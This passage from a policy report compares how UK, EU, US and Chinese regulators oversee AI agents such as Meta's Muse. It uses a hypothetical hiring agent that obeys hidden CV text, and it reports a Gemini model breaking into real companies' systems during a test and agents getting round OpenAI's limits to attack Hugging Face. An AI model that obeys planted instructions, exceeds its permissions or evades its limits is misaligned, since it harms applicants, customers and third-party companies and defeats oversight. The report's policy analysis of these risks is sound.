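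Licensing may have affected Muse more than the talks did. Unlike the American version, the British one couldn't initially read bank statements or see balances, investments or mortgage details. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences. Meta could legally refuse a test, but offering a financial service without a required licence would have been illegal.

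### What the regulators did together

The four regulators set up one online form where people can report privacy, payment or consumer rights problems with Muse or other agents. Someone whose agent buys the wrong train ticket and shares their passport number with the seller doesn't have to work out which problem belongs to which regulator. The form also helps the regulators notice patterns that no single office would see.

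The form only works if people notice that something went wrong and know that an agent caused it. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's assistant might know neither. The regulators would find more of these cases if they also asked shops, banks and gyms to report unusual behaviour by agents.

The CMA and ICO also published joint advice for consumers. They suggest weighing an agent's benefits against the risk of mistakes, and checking what it can do without asking and whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. They also remind consumers that it is possible to start with the most limited mode.

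This is sensible advice, but users may still choose settings that are too permissive, as they did in Yan's experiment. The CMA places the main duty on suppliers, which must make the controls easy to use. The regulators will find out whether Meta has done so only as they watch people use Muse.

### What the forum cannot do

The DRCF has no powers of its own, so it can't license an agent, demand documents or fine anyone. Its 2025/26 workplan describes it as non-statutory, meaning that no law created it, and its *Call for Views* (2025) states that it isn't a separate legal entity. Anything a company sends to the forum counts as sent to each of the four regulators, and a friendly meeting with the forum doesn't protect a company from a later investigation.

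Its members have much stronger powers. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide whether a company has broken consumer law without going to court first, as the government explained in its *Joint statement on consumer protection* (2025). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The ICO can fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. When the four regulators make a joint request, a company has to consider what each could do separately.

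Cooperation without that threat has worked poorly in at least one case, involving Meta. The FCA found illegal financial advertisements on Meta's platforms and repeated its check in December 2025. The Star's *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the work, the FCA had seen no material change in Meta's approach despite regular contact. Meta rejected any suggestion that it ignores the FCA's reports. Part of the difficulty is that the FCA knows which financial offers are illegal, but Parliament gave Ofcom the main powers to make platforms deal with fraudulent advertising.

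The forum's membership is weak on cybersecurity because it doesn't include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. The NCSC isn't a regulator and can't fine companies, so it gives advice and helps victims. It co-signed the six agencies' guidance on agents.

The NCSC's 2023 agreement with the ICO is one way to connect the two kinds of body. The NCSC promised not to pass on what a company tells it in confidence without asking the company first, and the ICO agreed to look at how it could reward companies that seek the NCSC's help. A company under attack can then call the experts without automatically alerting the regulator that might punish it. The drawback is that the ICO may learn less about the attack, or learn about it later.

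Some security problems still reach the forum through its members, because data protection law requires companies to secure personal data and the FCA expects financial firms to withstand disruption. But if a prompt injection caused a small manufacturer's agent to delete the company's design files, and nobody's personal data or money was involved, none of the four regulators would have an obvious reason to take the case. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill only part of this gap, since it covers essential services and their important suppliers.

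Public services are another gap. Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service, wrote on November 17 that as far as he knew, nobody senior in government had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. The four regulators mainly protect people as consumers, and an agent's mistake can do more harm when the other party is the state. If an agent enters the wrong income on a benefit claim, the claimant could lose money needed for rent or have to repay an overpayment months later. Someone has to decide whether the benefits office will accept an agent's application, how it will check that the claimant agreed, and who corrects errors. Loosemore worries that if the government waits, technology companies will settle these questions in practice.

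Nobody in the forum can impose a decision when its members disagree. Each regulator follows its own statute, and a company facing conflicting requirements can go to court or ask Parliament to change the law, but both are slow. UK competition law has a better procedure, in which the CMA shares its powers with regulators of particular industries, including the FCA and Ofcom, and decides who takes a case if they can't agree. No such procedure exists for a dispute between the FCA and the ICO over, for example, how long a bank should keep the records of a customer's agent.

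### What overlap costs and what it protects

The best evidence that overlapping regulators are expensive comes from the United States. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, by topic and measured how widely each topic was spread among agencies. Fragmentation is lowest when one agency handles a topic alone and rises as more agencies take similar shares. They then estimated each company's exposure to fragmentation from the topics that matter to its business.

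Companies with more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave. Some of the harm came from duplicated requirements, but more came from inconsistency between agencies.

The study covers federal agencies and ordinary companies, so it doesn't show how much the UK's arrangements add to the cost of an agent. It also measures the cost of regulation to companies, but not its benefits to the public. But the finding about inconsistency is useful, because regulators can remove contradictions without merging. If the FCA and the ICO agreed on one standard for agents' payment records, a start-up would need to build only one system, even if both regulators could still inspect it.

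Small firms are likely to benefit most from coordination between regulators. Companies that took part in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's (DRCF) work on agents said that data protection rules take a long time to navigate, and that start-ups and sole traders particularly need guidance. A five-person company that can't afford separate lawyers for four regulators, as Meta can, may drop the product.

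Overlap can also protect the public. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau compared duplication in government with backup parts in a machine, which keep it working when one part fails. Suppose two regulators each miss 30% of the serious faults in agents. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of those faults will get past both.

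Their mistakes are probably related, since both regulators depend on what the company shows them. Suppose the company withholds the evidence of 20% of the faults from both. Each regulator still misses 30% of the faults overall, but about 21% now get past both, so the second regulator adds much less protection than it seemed to. This makes the FCA's failed request for a test more serious. A regulator that runs its own test can find a fault the company doesn't know about or hasn't mentioned, whereas four regulators reading the same company presentation are likely to miss whatever it leaves out.

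The UK's four regulators also back each other up less than might be expected from their number, because they mostly examine different things. If the FCA misses a flaw in how an agent makes payments, the ICO is unlikely to catch it unless personal data also leaks.

### One AI regulator, or a lead for each case?

A single AI regulator would give companies one place to go and make it clear who was responsible for a failure. It could also bring together technical staff, who are scarce and expensive, so that four regulators would not have to compete for them. But it would have to decide which products count as AI. A shop could refuse a refund through an agent, a conventional program or an employee, and the customer would lose the same amount each time. Dividing these cases between regulators based on the software used would create a new kind of overlap.

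A single AI regulator would also need to understand payments, privacy, advertising and consumer contracts, or keep consulting the regulators that already do. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in the House of Lords in 2023, avoids some of this difficulty. It proposes an AI authority whose job would include looking for gaps in regulation and keeping existing regulators consistent, so the authority would mainly coordinate regulators rather than replace them.

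Britain merged several financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority, but this neither prevented poor supervision nor removed the need to coordinate with other bodies. The authority was supervising the bank Northern Rock when customers rushed to withdraw their savings in 2007. In *The Run on the Rock* (2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised that supervision. It also found that the authority, the Treasury and the Bank of England had lacked clear leadership in the crisis, despite a written agreement on their roles. Parliament later split the authority's work among successors that include the FCA.

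Appointing a lead regulator for each case would be a smaller change. The lead would collect the facts, arrange any tests and speak to the company, while the others kept their powers. The danger is that the others wait for a lead that is too lenient or too busy.

European data protection law offers a test of this arrangement, because one national authority leads each cross-border case and a board of all the authorities settles disputes. In a case about WhatsApp's explanations of how it uses personal data, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other countries' authorities objected, the board overruled Ireland on several points, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The procedure corrected what the other authorities saw as a weak decision, but the case took almost three years. Any regulator with the power to stop an agent should therefore be able to do so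 in an emergency without waiting for the lead authority.

For agents like Muse, a lead regulator looks better than a new AI regulator or a forum that relies on goodwill. The four regulators could choose the lead based on the most serious likely harm, which would probably mean the FCA for an agent that makes payments and the ICO for one that mainly reads private messages. One named regulator could settle disagreements about who leads within a week, much as the CMA does in competition cases.

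This would have helped with Muse only if the law had also required Meta to give notice and allow a test. If tests take up to three months to prepare and run, companies would have to announce large consumer agents at least three months before launch. British users would get some products later than Americans, and a company could leave Britain out of its first launch, as Meta did in September without any such rule. Parliament could limit these effects by applying the duty only to agents that can spend money or send messages for very large numbers of people. Start-ups could then launch first and talk to the regulators as they grow.

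## How do the European Union, the United States and China divide the work?

The European Union divides oversight of AI by product, so one authority supervises a model and another usually supervises the agents that other companies build on it. The United States writes voluntary security standards and leaves most enforcement to regulators, states and courts whose powers predate AI agents. In China, one agency leads and works with the authority for each industry. So far, none of the three generally requires a public authority to test an agent together with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

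A hypothetical hiring agent shows how this division works. An American laboratory develops the model, and a Spanish software company turns it into an agent that reads job applications, ranks candidates and books interviews. Employers in Rotterdam and San Francisco use it, and an employer in Shanghai uses a similar agent built on a Chinese model. One applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling AI systems to rank that CV first, and the agent does so. The agent also tends to rank people over 50 near the bottom.

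### Europe's split between models and systems

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which already check whether ordinary products meet EU safety rules, supervise most AI systems that other companies build on those models. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. The Dutch authority would therefore examine the Spanish company's agent and how the Rotterdam employer uses it, while the AI Office would supervise the American laboratory.

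*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that if one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office takes over enforcement for the agent too. If the American laboratory sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise it, even if it did the same job as the Spanish one. The AI Office would still need national authorities for any measure that requires physical force, such as entering an office against the owner's will.

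The AI Office gained its full powers over model developers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

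The Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on a model, and from whistleblowers. The Spanish company could use one of these to complain that the laboratory's technical documentation is inadequate. A rejected applicant has fewer options under the AI Act. It gives individuals no right to sue, so the applicant would have to rely on other laws.

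### Who protects the job applicants?

Several European authorities protect people's rights when a company uses an agent. Data protection authorities can investigate how the hiring agent uses applicants' personal details, and the GDPR restricts important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Age discrimination in employment is illegal throughout the EU, and equality bodies in many member states help people bring complaints about it.

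Article 77 of the AI Act lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, obtain the documents companies must keep about high-risk systems. If such an authority can't tell from the documents whether a system broke the law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. In the hiring case, testers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the rankings. Article 77 is one of the few legal provisions that explicitly connect people who understand discrimination with people who can test the product.

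The arrangement will be of limited use for about a year, because companies don't have to produce most of the required documents yet. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties start on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Discrimination and data protection law apply in the meantime. Since August, companies have also generally had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, so the hiring agent couldn't pose as a human recruiter when it emails applicants.

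Many agents will remain outside the high-risk category even after 2027. The refund agent that wrongly rejected customers' claims would probably not qualify, so the Act's strictest duties on accuracy, records and human oversight wouldn't apply. A rights authority could still use discrimination law but would start with less evidence.

### An agent with several makers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes regulators can trace a risk to a particular model or system and a particular company. This is harder with an agent, because its behaviour also depends on its tools, its permissions and where it operates.

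The hiring agent may have obeyed the hidden text because the model follows instructions too readily. The Spanish company may also have passed CVs to the model without checking them, or another supplier's document reader may have exposed text that a person wouldn't see. The Dutch authority can inspect the agent, but it may need information about the model that only the American laboratory has. Article 75 of the Act lets the authority ask the AI Office for help, and the Office has up to 30 days to answer. An agent that ranks 2,000 applicants a day could rank another 60,000 in that time unless the Dutch authority suspends it first.

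The document reader's supplier is in an even less clear position. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies making tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The main safeguard is their contract with the company that builds the agent. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

The Act also makes it harder to report an incident when several companies are involved. A developer has to report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its product. In the hiring case, each company could truthfully say it was still looking for that link. If an incident involves a high-risk system, the national authority must take suitable measures, but the Commission can choose whether to act against a model.

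A 2026 amendment deals with part of this problem. If the Rotterdam employer turns a general office assistant into a system for ranking applicants, the employer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then share technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and allow some testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not adapt its product for high-risk uses. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 limit a similar use of disclaimers. A disclaimer alone won't keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the rest of its sales material suggests high-risk uses.

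Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the split between provider and deployer also weakens human oversight. The Spanish company must design its agent so that people can monitor and stop it, and it can recommend that a recruiter review every rejection. The employer must assign competent staff, watch for risks and generally follow the instructions, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to carry out complex oversight measures. This is a weak point in the law because the employer sets the agent's permissions and is the first to see individual mistakes.

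### How much Europe leaves to companies

Most providers of high-risk systems decide for themselves which category their product belongs to and whether it meets the rules. They don't need a regulator's approval before selling it, and only a few need an outside assessment.

Classification can be difficult even for experts. In a study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, specialists couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers finished the Act, so the final text and the recent guidelines may have reduced that share. But agents create new ambiguities. For example, an agent that summarises leases for a law firm might become high-risk if it begins to assess evidence for a court.

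Technical standards should eventually set out how companies can comply. Industry representatives make up most of the European committee that writes them, partly because universities and charities often can't afford to take part. The standards describe ways to measure an agent's accuracy but don't set a minimum level.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants contributed. Developers who follow the code must assess the same kinds of severe risk that OpenAI's governance framework covers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also test how a model behaves when it uses tools as part of a larger system, which makes the code more relevant to agents than testing single answers would. Developers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate", and the code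 lists measures, such as systems for identifying agents, but doesn't require any of them.

When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused to sign. It must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

One reason to give companies this discretion is that agents change faster than lawmakers can revise a regulation, so a fixed list of safeguards might require outdated defences. But the discretion only works if regulators have enough expertise to challenge a company's choices.

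### Staffing in Brussels and the member states

The AI Office employed 125 people in late 2025, below its target of 140, and only some of them work on enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code had proposed 100 staff for the unit that enforces the model rules. METR, which studies a narrower set of risks, has about 30 staff.

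Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for its senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, and leading AI companies' European offices pay $241,000 to $422,000. The EU could probably never match the companies, but the UK institute's salaries suggest that a public body can pay considerably more. The AI Office also has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power it needs to test advanced models.

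National authorities are further behind. Each member state had to tell the Commission by August 2025 which office would be its single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026, only eight had reportedly done so. Germany's draft law would give its national body 100 staff, but they would also run a test environment and an advice service. If the Netherlands had only a few people who could test agents, they would have to divide their time between the hiring case and complaints about every other kind of AI system.

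The European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, coordinates national enforcement. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the board discussed enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between market surveillance authorities at its September 17 meeting. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest going further by having one central body pool the information that companies already submit. This would help the Dutch authority discover, for instance, that Spain had already received complaints about the same agent.

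### Have Europe's powers been enough so far?

No fine or market restriction imposed under the AI Act over an agent's conduct appears to be public. This is weak evidence of the law's strength or weakness, because the Commission has had its powers over model developers for only four months and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Legal experts doubt how far the EU's powers reach in cases like the summer's incidents, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. On September 18, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had guessed passwords and entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating the companies as part of the test.

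One reason for doubt is that the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a developer must still notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold. A lawyer could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached another company's servers, but the developer is unlikely to have planned for that.

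The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has called the Act a strong basis for dealing with these problems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also reports that some in Europe criticise the pace and funding of enforcement. Both views can be right, because regulators can do little with a broad power to inspect models if they have too few inspectors.

### American standards for agents

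NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the main US body working on security standards for agents. Its advice is voluntary, and so is the six agencies' security guidance, which US cyber agencies co-signed in May.

In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how well existing cybersecurity methods work for agents, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can access once it is in use. The last question matters most for the hiring agent, because restricting what it can do with an application would limit the damage even if the model can't reliably ignore hidden text.

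NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, turned this into a programme. NIST would help industry write technical standards, support open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and study how to establish an agent's identity and authority. It invited comments on a paper about identity and authorisation until April 2, and planned meetings with particular industries. The initiative also aims to secure American dominance in AI, so its security work has to serve a commercial goal as well. Better security often supports that goal, since companies are reluctant to buy agents they can't trust, but a strict standard could slow sales.

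In March, the centre published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Gardhouse and colleagues cite it among the research regulators could use to monitor agents continuously. A report on challenges can guide later standards, but an employer can't yet write a contract that requires the Spanish company to comply with it.

Voluntary standards can gain legal force indirectly, because a regulator or court may treat a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, offers a defence to companies that find a violation through internal review and substantially follow a NIST framework for managing AI risks. If other states did the same for agents, the centre's advice would matter much more, even though the centre lacks powers of its own.

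The White House has concentrated on frontier AI companies and models. A June 2026 executive order concerns the vetting of advanced models, and the Accord signed in September covers six companies' internal controls and auditors. Vetting can show a model's capabilities but not the permissions that an employer or bank will later give an agent that uses it.

### Fairness and lawsuits in the United States

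Federal law protects workers and job applicants aged 40 and over from age discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces it. The hiring agent's treatment of older applicants may be unintentional, which makes the case harder. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than others even if nobody intends the harm.

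The applicants could still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a discrimination case against a maker of hiring software could proceed, partly because the company had allegedly taken over work employers normally do themselves. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated, but the ruling means that a software company can't assume only its customers will face such claims.

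Lawsuits can give an injured person a direct remedy that the AI Act lacks and force companies to hand over internal records. But they are slow and expensive, and they usually start after the harm. An applicant who never learns that an agent ranked the applications is unlikely to sue.

U.S. states also enforce consumer protection law and their own AI laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this approach avoids the EU's problem of classifying each system by its intended use, but can miss powerful agents from smaller companies. In the hiring case, these laws would probably cover the American laboratory but not the Spanish software company that chose the agent's tools.

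### Banks without guidance on agents

US banking regulators have been more cautious than the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which published its expectations for agents in November. Federal banking agencies have spent 2026 "putting agentic AI outside their guidance", according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and called for the opposite approach.

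Even where guidance excludes AI agents, the law still requires banks to operate safely, protect customers' data and prevent money laundering, whether an agent or an employee does the work. Regulators may have good reason to wait before issuing detailed advice on agents, because it could be out of date within months.

Waiting leaves banks and examiners to work out for themselves how general duties apply. Payments are a difficult example. Under a 1978 law, American consumers generally have limited liability for electronic transfers they didn't authorise. The protection usually doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave account access, unless the customer had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The law doesn't clearly settle what happens when a customer gives an AI agent access and a hidden instruction misleads the agent into paying a fraudster.

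Guidance couldn't change that law, but it could set out what records banks should keep, when they should ask the customer for confirmation and how they should handle a disputed payment. Without such guidance, two banks might treat identical losses differently. NIST technical standards could help banks recognise an agent, but they wouldn't determine who should bear the loss.

Evidence of enforcement is limited in the United States too. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold software to replace staff on sales calls, but the case concerned its claims about earnings and refunds. No federal regulator appears to have penalised a company because its agent exceeded its permissions. The White House can coordinate most federal agencies, but it doesn't control state attorneys general or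 the courts, so a company may resolve a problem with one of them and still face the others.

### China's opinions on AI agents

On May 8, 2026, three Chinese government bodies jointly issued "implementation opinions" on agents: the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees online content and personal data; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic policy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for much industrial and technical policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes that the document promotes 19 uses of agents as well as safety measures. The government wants agents, new smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027.

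The opinions divide decisions into three levels: those only the user may make, those that require the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make on its own. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the full document, cites payments, file deletion and loan approval as examples of actions that companies may have to assign to one of these levels.

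This resembles how Dayos sorted its IT agent's tasks, but it is government policy for a whole country. For the Shanghai employer, a sensible version would let the agent book interviews alone, require a recruiter's approval before it rejects anyone, and leave job offers to people. The opinions don't contain these rules. They also give the final say to the user, here the employer, so they do little for applicants.

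Other laws give applicants some protection. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Chinese employment law prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including sex and ethnicity, but doesn't expressly list age. The same agent could therefore treat older applicants in a way that is lawful in Shanghai but unlawful in Rotterdam.

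China also comes closer than the other two to requiring a joint review board. Its trial rules on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require an ethics committee at organisations whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* reports that Chinese rules single out the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that threaten safety or health. Such rules could bring different experts together early, but they apply to research and development, so they may not cover a company that buys a finished agent and gives it too many permissions.

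### Do the opinions bind companies?

Sources differ on the opinions' legal status. Xinhua calls them guidelines. The Shanghai government's Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026) uses the same word but lists them under "Laws and Regulations". Geopolitechs writes that companies in sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements and testing, which could give the impression that the document itself creates those duties.

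The text supports a weaker reading, since it sets no penalties and no deadline for companies to comply. Many of its instructions to authorities are to research, explore, encourage or guide something. Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards. The official Chinese version of the opening, which Sinocism prints beside a translation, calls for a system that fits with existing rules and relies partly on industry self-discipline.

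The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) also presents the Opinions as a way to carry out the national "AI+" policy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. In the policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, describes the Opinions as a supporting policy document for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms. Wang expects legislation to follow.

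The opinions are therefore best understood as instructions to officials and a strong signal to companies. On their own, they don't appear to create a duty that a regulator could enforce against a private company. Companies may still follow them, because the same authorities write the later rules, approve products and choose which firms join pilot projects.

The opinions also leave the division of work among departments incomplete. In sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant industry regulator decide together where companies may use agents. A hospital's agent would presumably involve the health authorities, and a bank's agent the financial regulator. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely more on companies' self-assessments, reports to the authorities and rules set by platforms. The three issuing bodies coordinate the programme, but the opinions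 contain no list of tasks for each department and no procedure for resolving disagreements. They also don't specify whether hiring counts as sensitive.

### What China has enforced

Chinese companies reacted much faster to binding rules on a related product. Measures governing humanlike AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen disabled custom agents around that date. *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June and that users protested about losing their chat histories. The rules exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants, so they probably wouldn't cover the hiring agent.

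This shows that Chinese rules can change products quickly, although Doubao described its decision only as a product adjustment. A drawback of the rules' uncertain boundaries is that the companies removed whole features, which was probably easier than checking every agent users created.

Chinese regulators have also acted against some platforms that host agents. By September 2, a national campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The published examples included platforms whose agents had sexually explicit profiles or produced dialogue harmful to minors. These cases all concerned content, and none involved an agent misusing an account or a payment. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) similarly identifies content labelling and sector-specific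 rules as the main drivers of enforcement that year.

Courts may deal with more of the harm that agents cause. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software in an opinion on AI cases. A person who suffers harm must therefore also prove that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers relative to users. That would help a user whose agent made an unexpected payment, but the user would still need evidence of fault, which the provider usually holds.

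According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think Western fears about agents escaping control assume that agents have unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap their spending, limit their computing power and set up systems to shut them down. This is a good argument for least privilege, but it is less reassuring about the most capable models, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face found ways around the limits OpenAI had set.

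### Gaps that all three share

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets security rules for agents? | The AI Act, with detail from industry standards and a voluntary code | NIST and cyber agencies, through voluntary advice; some states regulate large developers | The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry; the May opinions call for more standards |
| Who protects rights and fairness? | Data protection authorities and equality bodies | Employment and consumer regulators, states and courts | The Cyberspace Administration for personal data; ethics committees for some research; courts |
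| Who enforces? | The AI Office for models; national authorities for most systems | Existing federal and state regulators, and private lawsuits | The Cyberspace Administration with industry regulators |
| Who coordinates? | The AI Board and the Commission | The White House for most federal agencies; nobody for states and courts | The three bodies that issued the opinions |
| Known enforcement involving agents | No public fine or restriction over an agent's conduct | A Californian investigation; a federal case about sales claims | Action against platforms over agents' content |
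| What falls between? | Toolmakers, and agents outside the high-risk list | Agents from smaller companies, and banks' use of agents | Disputes between departments, and people affected by someone else's agent |

The most serious gap that all three share is in oversight of the agent as a working whole. A regulator can examine the American laboratory's model and the Spanish company's software without learning that the Rotterdam employer also gave the agent access to staff medical records. The employer may have made that change in a few minutes, long after anyone assessed the product. A modest remedy would require companies to keep a dated register, like the refund shop's, of important agents' tools and permissions, and to show it to any regulator with authority over the case. The register would let the authorities start from the same facts, though it wouldn't prove that an agent was safe.

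Each system also protects users better than the other people an agent affects. The rejected applicant, like the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list, may not know that an agent was involved. Europe has the best legal basis for protecting these people, because its rights authorities will be able to obtain documents and request tests. The United States gives applicants a stronger route to court if they can find out what happened. China's right to an explanation could help applicants there find out, if employers answer fully.

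A third problem is the lack of public cases about agents that exceeded their authority. Regulators may have settled some privately, and most of the relevant rules are new. But until a regulator publishes one, companies can't see what evidence it expected, which company it held responsible, or whether the security and rights specialists worked on it together.
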